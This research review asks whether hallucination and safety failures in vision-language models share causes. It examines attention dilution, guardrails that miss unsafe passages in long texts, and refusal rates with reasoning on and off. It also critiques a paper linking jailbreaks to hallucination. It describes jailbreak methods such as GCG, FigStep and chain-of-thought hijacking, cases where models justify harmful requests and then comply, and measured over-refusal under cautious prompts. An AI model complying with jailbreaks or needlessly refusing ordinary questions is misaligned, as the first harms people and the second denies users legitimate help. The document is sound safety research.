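Part of the gap comes from the output format, since a list of coordinates has no obvious place for a refusal. Shayegani and colleagues tested this by telling the models they could return placeholder coordinates if a request was unsafe. Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on the direct-harm requests rose from 9.7% to 39.5%, which was still about half its original refusal rate for questions. On requests that invite stereotypes about people in a picture, its refusal rate fell slightly, from 15.0% to 11.8%.

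The clearest case of a model recognizing danger but not refusing was VisionReasoner-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the stereotype requests, its reasoning supported refusal 64.5% of the time, but it still marked a target in more than 99% of its answers.

The training experiments suggest that the missing link between seeing danger and refusing is specific to the form of the output. After training on 20 refusals of questions and no safety examples for locating objects, Qwen3-VL-8B refused only 1.8% of the direct-harm requests to locate something. Training instead on 100 refusals in the locating format raised that rate to 94.2% and refusals of questions to 95.6%. The smaller number of examples is unlikely to explain the 1.8% rate, because those 20 examples were enough to increase refusals of questions.

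With the full training mixture, the model refused 96.5% of these requests to locate something, though over-refusal also rose on a separate benchmark. Its accuracy at locating ordinary objects was 65.5% before training and 65.4% after. The vision encoder and projector, which first process the image, did not change during training, so the model became safer without any improvement in those components.

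### How much of the failure is blindness?

The tracing study gives the most direct estimate of how often models miss a danger when the harm depends on an image. In 17 of the 78 missed hazards (22%), the model failed to perceive the hazard even when asked about it directly. Adding the seven cases where it may have been biased towards "yes" raises this to 31%. For the two newer models, it was 9 of 56 (16%). In the cases that Xiao and colleagues inspected, 37% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers ignored the visual risk. This is best read as an upper limit on how often the model missed the danger in those cases, because it may have seen a danger without mentioning it.

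These estimates won't hold for every kind of image. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests whether models recognize unsafe actions in the home. For minor hazards, the main error was leaving out a relevant object, at rates of 65.5% for Qwen3-VL-30B and 48.0% for GPT-5.1. For potentially fatal hazards, which were easier to see, failures to anticipate the consequences became more common, reaching 17.2% for Qwen3-VL-30B. The models may have detected some of the omitted objects without using them, so the omission rates may overstate how often they failed to see an object.

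For reasonably visible hazards in still images, failure to see the hazard probably accounts for between a sixth and a third of safety failures. In most of the rest, the model had the information but did not connect it to the text of the request, or used it without drawing the safety conclusion. Weak perception can contribute to both hallucination and safety failures.

Hallucination can make a model look safer. *SAVeS* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-32B correctly helped with a task in a safe scene, but refused after the researchers added decoy circles or a sticker reading "DANGER". It sometimes described hazards that weren't there. In another scene, with a real spill, a LLaVA model refused for reasons unrelated to the spill. A test that counts only refusals would score that answer as a success, so a model that stopped inventing hazards could seem to become less safe.

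## Does attention spread over too many tokens explain both failures?

Attention dilution is easier to test as an explanation than language priors or weak grounding. If it causes both failures, both should become more common as the number of tokens grows. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can add thousands of tokens to those from the image.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose that one token matters and N others do not. If the others all have the same attention score, and the score of the token that matters is higher by s, its attention weight is:

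w = eˢ / (eˢ + N)

With s = 5, eˢ is about 148. The token's weight is 148/348, or 0.43, when N is 200, and 148/3,148, or 0.05, when N is 3,000. It loses almost nine-tenths of its weight although its score hasn't changed.

A fairly small increase in the score can undo this loss. If N grows 15-fold, eˢ must also grow 15-fold to keep the weight at 0.43, so s must rise by ln 15, from 5 to about 7.7. Attention heads compute scores with learned parameters, so training on long inputs can widen the gap between the scores of relevant tokens and the rest, which can prevent dilution.

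The effect also depends on what the extra tokens contain. If k tokens show the relevant object, their combined weight is k·eˢ / (k·eˢ + N). A larger version of the same picture has more tokens for both the object and the background. If both grow in proportion, the object's share of the attention to the image stays the same. The user's request keeps the same number of tokens, so a larger image should dilute attention to a harmful request more than attention to the objects in the picture.

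### Weight and influence

Attention weight is an imperfect measure of how much a token influences the output. An attention head multiplies each weight by a vector it computes from the token, so a token with a large weight and a short vector adds very little to the head's output.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that certain image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, mostly in the background, drew a lot of attention from every word, whether the word was "knife" or "cup". These tokens' hidden states had extreme values in the same two dimensions as the marker that begins the text. That marker is an attention sink, a token that gets a lot of attention but contributes little, and Kang and colleagues call the image tokens "visual attention sinks". When they stopped the text from attending to these tokens, the model performed about as well as before. Blocking the same number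 of random image tokens made its performance much worse.

A model's total attention to an image can therefore fall without any loss of information, if the fall is confined to the sinks. The total can also stay high while the model extracts little information from the image.

Kang and colleagues then moved 60% of the attention on sink tokens to the other image tokens, in heads that already focused on the image. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 45.0% to 43.2% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 30.5% to 30.1% in Qwen2-VL-7B. These drops are smaller than we would expect if a lack of attention to the image were the main cause of hallucination. However, the method divided the extra attention in proportion to the existing weights, so tokens that had received little attention gained little.

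### Longer reasoning and hallucination

Models that reason in writing offer a natural test of this explanation, because the text keeps growing while the image stays the same. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight such models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. All eight hallucinated more than their base models on a set of five perception benchmarks. The reasoning models also gave less attention to the image, and that attention fell further when the researchers made the reasoning longer. The paper shows the relation between length and attention in heatmaps, without a coefficient, so its strength is hard to judge.

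A comparison with the base model also can't separate the effect of reasoning length from the effect of training. The two 7B models that reasoned longest on perception questions, R1-OneVision and OpenVLThinker, were the least accurate, at 55.7% and 59.2%, compared with 60.3% to 63.3% for the other four. But they were also the only two of the six trained to imitate worked examples before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found that this kind of training is associated with worse perception, so the longer reasoning may not be the cause of the lower accuracy.

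They therefore also varied the length of reasoning within each model, by steering it along the average difference between its hidden states during long and short reasoning. As the reasoning grew longer, accuracy generally rose and then fell, peaking at shorter lengths on perception questions than on mathematics. Leaving the reasoning section empty lowered accuracy on both. Dilution alone would cause a steady decline, so a moderate amount of reasoning must help enough to outweigh any dilution. The later decline is consistent with dilution, but a longer chain of reasoning also has more steps that can go wrong.

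Later studies have also found a fall in attention to the image. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) reports that reasoning models attend less to image tokens than their base models do. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes a similar decay in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, which is more severe on mathematical problems. Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, tested three newer models, GLM-4.6V-Flash and two sizes of Qwen3-VL-Thinking. Annotators marked the parts of the image needed to answer each of 900 questions from three benchmarks. Attention to those parts fell by 53% to 91% between the first token of the reasoning and the last token of the answer, depending on the model and benchmark.

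Added length alone is unlikely to explain the largest of these falls. If the existing tokens' scores stayed the same and the new tokens had average scores, a 91% fall would require the sequence to become about 11 times as long. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that means roughly 10,000 tokens of reasoning, but Raghu and Pandev capped the output at 8,192. Unless the inputs were shorter, the image tokens' scores must also have fallen relative to the text tokens' scores. That drop could be harmless if the model had already extracted what it needed from the image.

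Whether the fall in attention to the image is associated with errors depends on the task. On HallusionBench, responses with wrong answers had less attention to the image throughout than correct ones. On MathVista, a set of math problems with pictures, wrong responses began with more attention to the image than correct ones and ended with less, but the two did not differ significantly over the reasoning as a whole. Attention fell in nearly all responses, including correct ones, so a fall is not enough to cause an error. Raghu and Pandev describe their evidence as correlational.

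*Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the 30% of output tokens with the least attention to the image were hallucinated markedly more often than the rest. This does not establish that dilution causes hallucination, because a model that infers an object from the preceding text would show the same pattern without dilution.

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MM-THEBench*, measured the relation between length and hallucination more directly. They had a language model compare each step of a model's reasoning with a checked reference solution. They divided the length of the reasoning by the length of the reference, which partly corrects for harder questions needing more steps. Across five models, including Claude Opus 4.1, this relative length correlated with perception errors at 0.05 to 0.13 and with reasoning errors at 0.05 to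 0.23.

Even at the highest of these correlations, length accounts for about 5% of the variation in hallucination. For perception, which losing attention to the image should affect most, it accounts for less than 2%. A correlation could understate a relation that first falls and then rises, as in Liu and colleagues' steering experiment, but these correlations show little sign that hallucination steadily increases with length.

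The kind of reasoning a model writes may matter more than its length. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) reports about five times as many hallucinations in associative steps, where the model moves from the picture's contents to related ideas, as in its other reasoning. Hallucination rates in the reasoning and in the final answer were also strongly correlated (above 0.96). These results suggest that errors arise at particular steps and carry over into the answer. A longer chain would then be a problem mainly when it contains more associative steps.

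### Harmful passages in long texts

The best evidence for dilution comes from a safety study, though it used no images. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guardrails, counting strict and loose settings separately. Guardrails are separate models that check whether a request or an answer is unsafe. The study placed safe and unsafe passages in neutral text from Wikipedia. The table shows the share of unsafe passages detected at four total lengths.

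| Guardrail | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Average of all 15 | 73.1% | 60.8% | 43.8% | 23.0% |

On average, the guardrails recognized safe passages almost as well in the longest texts as in the shortest.

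Chen and colleagues also filled the text with copies of the unsafe passage to separate dilution from length. Detection fell from 85.4% to 67.5% between the shortest and longest texts, compared with 76.0% to 25.1% with neutral filler. Most of the loss with filler therefore came from the unsafe passage's shrinking share of the text. The 18-point fall with repeated passages must have another cause, such as a limit on how much text a model can handle.

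Attention changed in much the same way. In six guardrails, attention from the token that produces the verdict to the unsafe passage was 3.0 to 5.1 times lower in the longest texts than in the shortest. When the passage filled the text, attention to it was higher in the longest texts. The text became 128 times as long, so evenly spread attention to a passage of fixed length would have fallen by a factor of 128. The much smaller measured drop shows how far attention heads can limit dilution.

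Chen and colleagues also restricted a guardrail to the unsafe passage, which raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%. They then left the filler in place and multiplied attention to the passage by eight in the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured it. Detection rose by 6.4 percentage points, while the same change in random heads had almost no effect. Attention to the passage therefore affects the verdict, but boosting it in these heads raised detection less than a third as much as removing the filler did. Other heads may account for some of the difference, and harmless filler may itself push the verdict towards "safe".

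One of their remedies in effect raises s. They divided all attention scores in selected heads by a number below one, which widens the gaps between the scores. Dividing by 0.5 would turn a difference of 5 into 10 and raise the weight of one token among 3,000 others from 0.05 to 0.88. This doesn't require knowing where the unsafe passage is. With settings chosen for each text length, the average F1 score for detecting unsafe text rose from 64.9% to 76.4%. Splitting the text into short pieces and checking each one raised it to 82.0%.

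These results are weak evidence about refusals in vision-language models. A guardrail has to find one unsafe passage in otherwise irrelevant text, whereas a user's harmful request is usually the main thing a vision-language model has to respond to. The loss of detection also differed widely between guardrails. At 4,096 words, LlamaGuard3 had lost more than half of its original detection rate, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard had lost very little.

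### Longer reasoning and refusal

Early comparisons of multimodal reasoning models with their base models had mixed results. *SafeMLRM* (2025) found that the reasoning models were generally less safe, with one exception. *Think in Safety* (2025) also found widespread safety problems, but some models became safer after extended reasoning. As with hallucination, these comparisons can't separate the effects of reasoning and extra training.

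Newer models let the user switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Two Modes*, tested Google's Gemma-4-E4B and two sizes of Qwen3.5. On USB-Hard, a difficult set of harmful requests with images, switching reasoning on raised the attack success rate by 14.3 to 21.8 points. In one case, Qwen3.5-4B refused with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it justified the request and then complied. The effect also occurs without images. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), switching reasoning on raised the rate of unsafe answers in four text-only Qwen3 models by 1.7 to 9.1 points.

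Wang and colleagues' training experiment suggests that length isn't the main problem. They rewarded safe answers, penalized harmful content in the reasoning, and used each model's direct answers as a reference when those were safer. After training, the gap between the two modes was only 2.8 to 3.8 points, although the reasoning was as long as before in one model and 19% to 30% longer in the other two. They measured these lengths on harmless requests that look risky, so the reasoning about harmful requests may have become shorter.

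If longer reasoning diluted attention to the harmful words in a request, it should make a model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. We can check this in five models whose reasoning can be turned on or off, using the refusal rates that Zhang and colleagues collected for their blank-image study. The table shows each model's results for text-only requests, with reasoning off and then on. Separation (d′) measures how well a model's refusals distinguish the two kinds of request.

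| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.4% → 76.8% | 31.5% → 3.5% | 2.16 → 2.54 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 79.8% → 77.1% | 19.9% → 12.9% | 1.68 → 1.88 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 93.9% → 90.7% | 43.6% → 22.9% | 1.70 → 2.06 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.2% → 95.8% | 87.4% → 57.6% | 1.25 → 1.59 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 98.6% → 92.7% | 81.4% → 40.9% | 1.29 → 1.67 |

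With reasoning on, all five models refused fewer harmful requests, but they also refused fewer harmless ones, and they separated the two better. With a blank image attached, separation improved in four of the five and fell in Qwen3.8-27B. A loss of attention to the harmful words does not easily explain this pattern. It looks more like the models became less ready to refuse overall and somewhat better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

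Dilution should also weaken a refusal gradually as the reasoning gets longer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found instead that in text-only models, a trained classifier could largely predict from the model's internal state whether it would refuse, before it had written any reasoning. Once the reasoning had begun, continuing it rarely changed the outcome. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), which spread the parts of a harmful goal across a long text, more reasoning effort made GPT-oss-120b safer at every text length. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for dilution, reporting that refusal-related signals in text models weaken when harmless reasoning becomes very long.

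### Where the number of tokens matters

The prediction holds best for text guardrails that must find a small unsafe passage in a long text. Weaker guardrails already miss many more passages at about 1,000 words, while the strongest perform about the same up to about 4,000. For hallucination, the prediction may hold when reasoning continues well past a useful length on a task that needs the image throughout, but the correlations suggest that any effect is small.

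Dilution, the spread of attention over too many tokens, doesn't explain most of the refusals that change when a user attaches an image. A small image usually has nearly the same effect as a large one, and filler text of equal length usually does not. Dilution also doesn't explain why models overlook a hazard in a picture. Missed hazards got less attention relative to their size than caught ones. For a small region, that ratio is close to eˢ however many tokens the image has, where s is the region's attention score relative to the rest of the image. A lower ratio therefore suggests that the hazard itself scored lower, not that more tokens competed with it.

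Very long inputs are the only case where dilution could still cause both failures, because none of these experiments measured both in the same model while varying the length. An experiment could insert between zero and 30,000 words of neutral filler text after a photograph and a harmful sentence, then ask the model either to answer a question about an object in the photograph or to respond to the sentence. If dilution causes both failures, hallucinations and harmful answers should both increase as filler is added, and decrease when copies of the photograph and the sentence replace the filler at the same total length.

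## Does the published case for a single mechanism hold?

Jin and colleagues make the most direct argument for a single mechanism. Like the dilution hypothesis, their argument is about attention, but it concerns where attention goes rather than how many tokens share it. They argue that a model hallucinates when attention moves away from the relevant part of the input, and that a jailbreak, an input altered to get a harmful answer, succeeds through similar changes inside the model.

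Jin and colleagues open with an optical illusion involving yellow lines. LLaVA-1.5 and another early open model, MiniGPT-4, both misjudged the lengths of the lines, but judged them correctly once the prompt included instructions designed to block jailbreaks. Conversely, a method for reducing hallucination made the models refuse jailbreak prompts that had worked before. Jin and colleagues support this with two mathematical propositions, some optimization experiments and a larger test of whether remedies for one problem also reduce the other.

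### The two losses

A loss is a number that an optimizer tries to make small. For jailbreaks, Jin and colleagues use a standard one:

L_jailbreak = −log p(y* | input)

Here y* is the answer the attacker wants. A lower loss means a more successful attack. The loss is 4.6 if the model gives y* a probability of 1%, and 0.1 if the attacker raises that probability to 90%.

The hallucination loss doesn't use the model's answer at all. It depends on a chosen position t in the input and on the attention weights A(i,j) from each output position i:

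L_hallucination = Σᵢ [ −log A(i,t) + λ Σⱼ log A(i,j) ], where j runs over every position except t

The first term shrinks as attention to t grows, and the second, weighted by λ, shrinks as attention to the other positions falls.

This formula doesn't depend on whether a statement is true or what an image shows. Moving attention to t could reduce hallucination or increase it. If the question is about a dog and t is an image token that shows the dog, a lower loss should make the answer more accurate. Jin and colleagues describe the loss as a way to both model and mitigate hallucination, but they give no rule for telling which it does in a particular case.

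The loss is also an unreliable measure of attention to t. Suppose there are three positions and λ is 1. If t has a weight of 0.2 and the other two have 0.4 each, the loss is −0.22. If the other two weights change to 0.79 and 0.01, the loss falls to −3.23, although t still has a weight of 0.2 and most of the attention is now on a single position other than t.

### Do the losses reach the same limit?

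According to the first proposition, the two losses have the same limit as the model concentrates on its targets. Jin and colleagues assume that each logit except the target's is a fraction βⱼ of the target's logit, and that each attention weight except the one on t is a fraction ηⱼ of the weight on t. They let the sum of the βⱼ and the sum of the ηⱼ go to zero, and λ go to zero faster than the βⱼ.

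If λ vanishes fast enough, the hallucination loss does go to zero under these conditions, because t gets all the attention. The jailbreak loss need not. A token whose logit is zero still has some probability, because the model converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating them, and e⁰ is 1. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, roughly the size of LLaVA-1.5's, and every other logit at zero, the loss for one output token is:

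log(eᶻ + 31,999) − z, where z is the target's logit

When z is 5, the loss is about 5.4 and the target's probability is below 0.5%. When z is 20, the loss is below 0.0001. The two losses therefore share a limit only if the target's logit also becomes large, which the proposition does not assume.

Adding that assumption would make the proposition correct but not very informative, because the negative logarithm of a share always goes to zero as the share goes to one. The same is true of a loss that rewards a model for answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France.

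The condition on λ matters too. If λ is 0.1, the smallest value Jin and colleagues report using, and 50 other positions each get a thousandth of the attention that t gets, the hallucination loss is about −35 per output token. It keeps falling as attention becomes more concentrated, whereas the jailbreak loss cannot go below zero.

The proof in the appendix does not close these gaps. It sets the difference between the losses to zero and solves for ηⱼ, so it assumes the equality it is supposed to derive. It also leaves the target token out of the sum used to turn logits into probabilities. With a target logit of 20 and the rest at zero, the formula gives a jailbreak loss of −9.6, but this loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, which cannot be below zero.

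### Do the gradients share a component?

A loss's gradient lists how much the loss would change with a small change in each number it depends on. If two losses have similar gradients, a small step that reduces one will also tend to reduce the other. The second proposition states that the gradients of the jailbreak and hallucination losses have a component in common, and that they align when λ is large. The component is:

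Δ(i,j) = A(i,j) · (gⱼ − ḡᵢ) · vⱼ

Here gⱼ describes how position j's attention score responds to a change at position i, ḡᵢ is the attention-weighted average of these responses, and vⱼ is the information that j passes on.

The first proposition holds only when λ is near zero and this one only when λ is large, so no single version of the hallucination loss satisfies both conditions.

The shared component also does not follow from the definitions. The hallucination loss depends only on attention weights, so its gradient cannot contain vⱼ. The first expression for this gradient in the appendix lacks vⱼ, which appears only when Jin and colleagues rewrite the expression in terms of Δ. The two gradients share only the derivative of the attention weights, which is in the gradient of any loss that depends on attention, including a loss for a correct and harmless answer.

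Their formula would not explain the effect of λ either. For each i, the terms A(i,j) · (gⱼ − ḡᵢ) add up to zero over all positions, because ḡᵢ is the weighted average of the gⱼ. The terms for positions other than t therefore add up to minus the term for t, and the appendix's gradient simplifies to:

−(1 + λ) · Σᵢ A(i,t) · (gₜ − ḡᵢ)

A larger λ makes this gradient longer but does not change its direction, so it could not bring the gradient closer to any other. (The appendix keeps a factor of A(i,j) that should cancel when one differentiates a logarithm. Without that factor, the direction does depend on λ, but the claimed alignment still doesn't follow.)

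### What did the optimization experiments show?

The proof is weak, and the experiments don't make up for it. Jin and colleagues tested versions of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 with 7-billion-parameter language models on 50 commonsense questions, without giving the models any images. For jailbreaks, they ran GCG, an attack that adds a string of tokens to the prompt, here initially 20 exclamation marks, and repeatedly changes that string to make the target answer more likely. For hallucination, they fixed a target position and optimized the attention loss. Each run had 80 steps.

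Both losses fell in both models, while attention and logits became more concentrated on their targets. Jin and colleagues interpret the joint decline as a sign of one underlying process. But optimizers are designed to reduce the losses they are given, so two losses will usually both fall even if they measure unrelated things. They also suggest that such a decline would show that one process can reduce both vulnerabilities, but for jailbreaks a falling loss means the opposite, since the attacker's answer is becoming more likely.

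The cosine similarity between the gradients was above 0.93 in both models at all four values of λ, from 0.1 to 100. Two random directions with thousands of components would have a similarity close to zero, so this figure needs an explanation.

A common mechanism could produce this result, but so could a few components that dominate most gradients in the model. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, which drops to zero without their first component. Some positions and dimensions do have outsized values in these models, such as the attention sinks in LLaVA-1.5, but nobody has checked whether they explain the gradients here.

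The experiment needed an unrelated loss as a control, such as the probability of the correct answer to the same question or attention to a randomly chosen position. If the gradient of this third loss also had a similarity of about 0.93 to the other two, the similarity would be a general property of the network. The MiniGPT-4 results weakly suggest this. The similarity was already 0.934 at λ = 0.1, where the second proposition makes no prediction, and rose only to 0.968 at λ = 100.

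Even with that control, the experiment would show little about hallucination in vision-language models, because it includes no images for a model to describe falsely. It also doesn't test why adding an image changes whether a model refuses, which is the main puzzle on the safety side.

### Remedies tested on the other failure

The crossed remedies are the strongest part of the case because Jin and colleagues tested them with images and measured behaviour. They tested two methods for reducing hallucination, VCD and OPERA. VCD subtracts the model's output for a distorted image, and OPERA penalizes text that relies on a few summary tokens. They also tested two prompts designed to block jailbreaks. Goal Prioritization tells the model to put safety before helpfulness and to write "internal thoughts" before its final response. AdaShield-Static tells the model to examine the image for harmful content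 and to begin any refusal with "I am sorry".

The table shows the share of correct answers on HallusionBench and the success rate of FigStep, an attack that prints the forbidden request inside the image.

| Remedy | LLaVA-1.5, correct answers | LLaVA-1.5, attack success | MiniGPT-4, correct answers | MiniGPT-4, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 82.2% | 15.2% | 74.8% |
| OPERA | 42.8% | 34.8% | 41.2% | 27.4% |
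| VCD | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.2% | 25.2% |
| Goal Prioritization | 32.4% | 36.4% | 30.4% | 28.6% |
| AdaShield-Static | 30.2% | 27.8% | 28.6% | 23.6% |

Every remedy improved both scores in both models. Correctness also rose by 11 to 25 points on a second hallucination benchmark, AutoHallusion, and the success rate of a second attack, MML, fell by 37 to 54 points.

If one mechanism caused both failures, a remedy that corrects more of one should usually correct more of the other. The four remedies don't show this pattern. AdaShield-Static was the least effective against hallucination and the most effective against attacks in both models, on all benchmarks. OPERA was always more effective than VCD against hallucination and less effective against attacks. Four remedies are too few to rule out a shared mechanism, especially if some also have other effects, but their ranking doesn't support one.

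### Are the hallucination gains real?

The HallusionBench scores are hard to interpret. The questions have yes-or-no answers, and Guan and colleagues found that random guessing gets 46.0% of them right. If Jin and colleagues measured plain accuracy, every score in their table, including those after the remedies, is worse than random guessing. If they used one of the benchmark's stricter measures, the 42.8% that a small LLaVA model reached with OPERA is either well above GPT-4V's 31.4% for question pairs or close to its 44.2% for getting every answer about an image right. Neither result is very plausible as a measure of how well the model sees. Jin and colleagues used 500 questions, while the full benchmark has 1,129, so a harder selection could explain some of the low scores.

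Scores can also fall below chance because Guan and colleagues count an unclear answer about an image as wrong. A prompt that makes the model reason briefly and then state a final answer could therefore raise the score just by making answers clearer. AdaShield-Static also includes an instruction to examine the image carefully, which might help with any visual question. About three-quarters of the errors that Guan and colleagues found in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 were wrong "yes" answers, so a prompt that made the model more likely to answer "no" would correct some of them without improving its visual perception. A suitable control would be a prompt with the same format and instruction to look carefully, but no mention of safety.

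Jin and colleagues report gains of 16 to 26 points from OPERA and VCD, much larger than other researchers have found. *OPERA* (2023), which introduced the OPERA method, reports that the share of long descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 45.0% to 44.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 31.8% to 26.2% for MiniGPT-4. In *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026), LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on another hallucination test was 81.5% with greedy decoding (always picking the most likely token), 81.6% with OPERA and 80.6% with VCD. The benchmarks differ, but the differences would have to be very large to explain the gap between these results.

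A more basic problem with VCD is that it can strengthen the hallucinations it is meant to correct. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) called VCD's improvements on POPE "highly misleading". In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the two models that Jin and colleagues used. For POPE questions that the model had answered with "yes", they measured how VCD changed its preference for "yes" over "no". A method that corrects hallucination should lower this preference when the object is absent. VCD raised it for 96.5% of the wrong answers, and by almost as much on average as for the right ones (3.32 compared with 3.60, in log-odds).

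Bendre and colleagues also replaced VCD's correction with a single constant, added for every question regardless of the image. The best constant gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, and did better than VCD and two related methods. In captioning, 57.2% of LLaVA's captions contained a hallucinated object with VCD, compared with 51.4% when random noise of a similar size replaced the correction and 50.0% with greedy decoding.

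VCD doesn't seem to correct hallucination in LLaVA, so a drop in attack success under VCD is not evidence that correcting hallucination makes the model safer. VCD changes how the model picks words, which could affect harmful answers without correcting hallucination.

### Are the safety gains real?

FigStep makes VCD's effect on attacks even harder to explain. If distorting the image makes the printed request unreadable, VCD's subtraction strengthens whatever the readable text contributes to the answer. This might help the model recognize the harm, but it might equally make the model follow the request more closely.

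Alternatively, the model may have become worse at reading or following text in images. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about text models, where apparent resistance to attack can reflect a lack of ability rather than a safety mechanism. One could check this by printing harmless requests in the same format. If LLaVA with VCD also followed those much less often, the lower attack success rate would mostly reflect a loss of ability.

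Jin and colleagues report no such test. Their appendices contain derivations, proofs and prompt templates, but no measure of over-refusal or of broken output.

The omission matters most for the two prompts. According to *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), the original AdaShield prompt also tells the model to proceed with harmless requests so that it doesn't become too defensive. The version in Jin and colleagues' appendix has no clear equivalent. It ends by telling the model to carry out the instruction "safely and correctly", and much of it concerns refusing legal advice. Such a prompt could lower attack success by making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

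Jin and colleagues also don't name the judge that decided which answers were unsafe. The choice of judge can change the result dramatically. In *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026) audited their own earlier tests of several defences, including a prompt modelled on AdaShield, on eight InternVL and Qwen models. Those tests had used keywords to detect refusals. Among 28,000 answers to harmless questions, 7,532 contained a keyword, but using a language-model judge, they put the number of real refusals at about 138. Most of the flagged answers had repeated safety wording from the prompt before answering the question. The scorer also counted empty answers as safe.

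Goal Prioritization prompts the model to discuss safety before it responds, so a keyword scorer could misclassify many harmful answers as refusals. If Jin and colleagues used a reliable judge instead, this problem would not arise.

The audit also estimated that models refused only 0.52% of harmless questions, which is a reason not to assume that the prompts cause widespread over-refusal. But Nutfullin and colleagues took those questions from a general test of visual ability, which is a much easier test of over-refusal than harmless requests that sound dangerous. They also used newer models than LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4.

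The two failures could also appear connected because of how evaluators score jailbreaks. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* reports that many answers from text models that evaluators count as successful jailbreaks may be hallucinations, meaning erroneous output rather than genuine safety breaches. If a jailbreak score includes these answers, a method that changes only one of the failures could appear to change both.

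### A narrower claim

A weaker version of the argument is still plausible. Almost everything a language model writes depends on attention, so an attack or decoding method that redistributes attention could change both how the model describes an image and which requests it refuses. The two failures would then share a vulnerability, even if ordinary hallucinations and ordinary safety failures had different causes.

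*Mirage in the Eyes* (2025) provides some support for the hallucination half of this claim. It describes an attack that increases hallucination in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 by manipulating attention sinks. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) take a similar intermediate position in their survey, *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, calling hallucinations and jailbreaks fundamentally different but able to influence each other. Nobody appears to have published a replication of Jin and colleagues' experiments or a direct reply to them.

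Their set-up could test the narrower claim with a few changes. One experiment would optimize a string of tokens to elicit harmful answers, add it to prompts that ask the model to describe ordinary photographs, and measure whether the model hallucinates more. Another would optimize a string to draw attention away from the relevant part of a photograph and measure whether the model refuses fewer harmful requests. The controls would be strings of the same length, optimized for a harmless target or for attention to a random position. If the two failures share a vulnerability, each attack should increase the other failure by more than its control does.

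## Do both failures come from a readiness to answer?

Another possible shared cause is that models are too ready to answer. Suppose a user sends a photograph of an access card and asks for the name on it, which is blurred. A model that invents a name has failed to abstain. If the user asks how to forge the card and the model explains, it has failed to refuse. In both cases, the model may have detected the problem and answered anyway.

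More precisely, the idea is that the model declines when p, the strength of its internal signals against answering, reaches a threshold T. These signals can come from missing evidence or from harm. Suppose p is 0.6 for the blurred name, 0.7 for the forgery request and 0.45 for a harmless question that sounds risky. With T at 0.5, the model declines the first two and answers the third. If T rises to 0.8, it answers all three, and if T falls to 0.4, it declines all three.

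Poor perception would make p too low because the model failed to detect the blur or the danger, and better vision could help. Excessive readiness to answer means that T is too high, which better vision would not change. If excessive readiness is the cause, pressure to comply should increase both invented details and harmful answers. Cautious instructions should reduce both, but also cause needless abstentions and refusals. The two failures share a mechanism only if one threshold governs both. A model could instead have separate thresholds for missing evidence and for harm, both set too high.

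A readiness to answer would explain only some hallucinations. When a model captioning an image mentions a fork that isn't there, no one has asked about a fork, so the model has no question to decline. When a POPE question is about an absent chair, the model should answer "no" rather than abstain.

### Caution and ordinary questions

*When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) tested the effect of caution on Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6 and Microsoft's Phi-3-Vision. The questions came from POPE and two general sets of questions about images, VQA-v2 and GQA, with 2,000 from each. Each model answered every question twice, once under an ordinary instruction and once when told to act as a "safe and cautious" assistant and abstain unless the evidence was clearly visible.

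Under the ordinary instruction, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.6 almost never abstained, and Phi-3 abstained on 4–7% of questions. Under the cautious instruction, abstention rose to 28–56% in Qwen3-VL, 36–44% in Phi-3, and 3–13% in LLaVA-1.6. For example, when asked where a bus was, Qwen3-VL answered "On the street" under the ordinary instruction and "Not visible" under the cautious one. (The paper labels the abstention rates as percentages but prints fractions, such as 0.56 for Qwen3-VL on POPE, which adds up to one with the 0.41 correct and 0.03 wrong in the paper's intervention results.)

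This fits the prediction that caution causes needless abstentions. But the "safety" instruction concerns only uncertainty and unsupported claims, so the result isn't evidence about harm. Some of the abstentions may also have been justified, because Gupta and Chakraborty counted abstentions on any question that a model had previously answered, rightly or wrongly.

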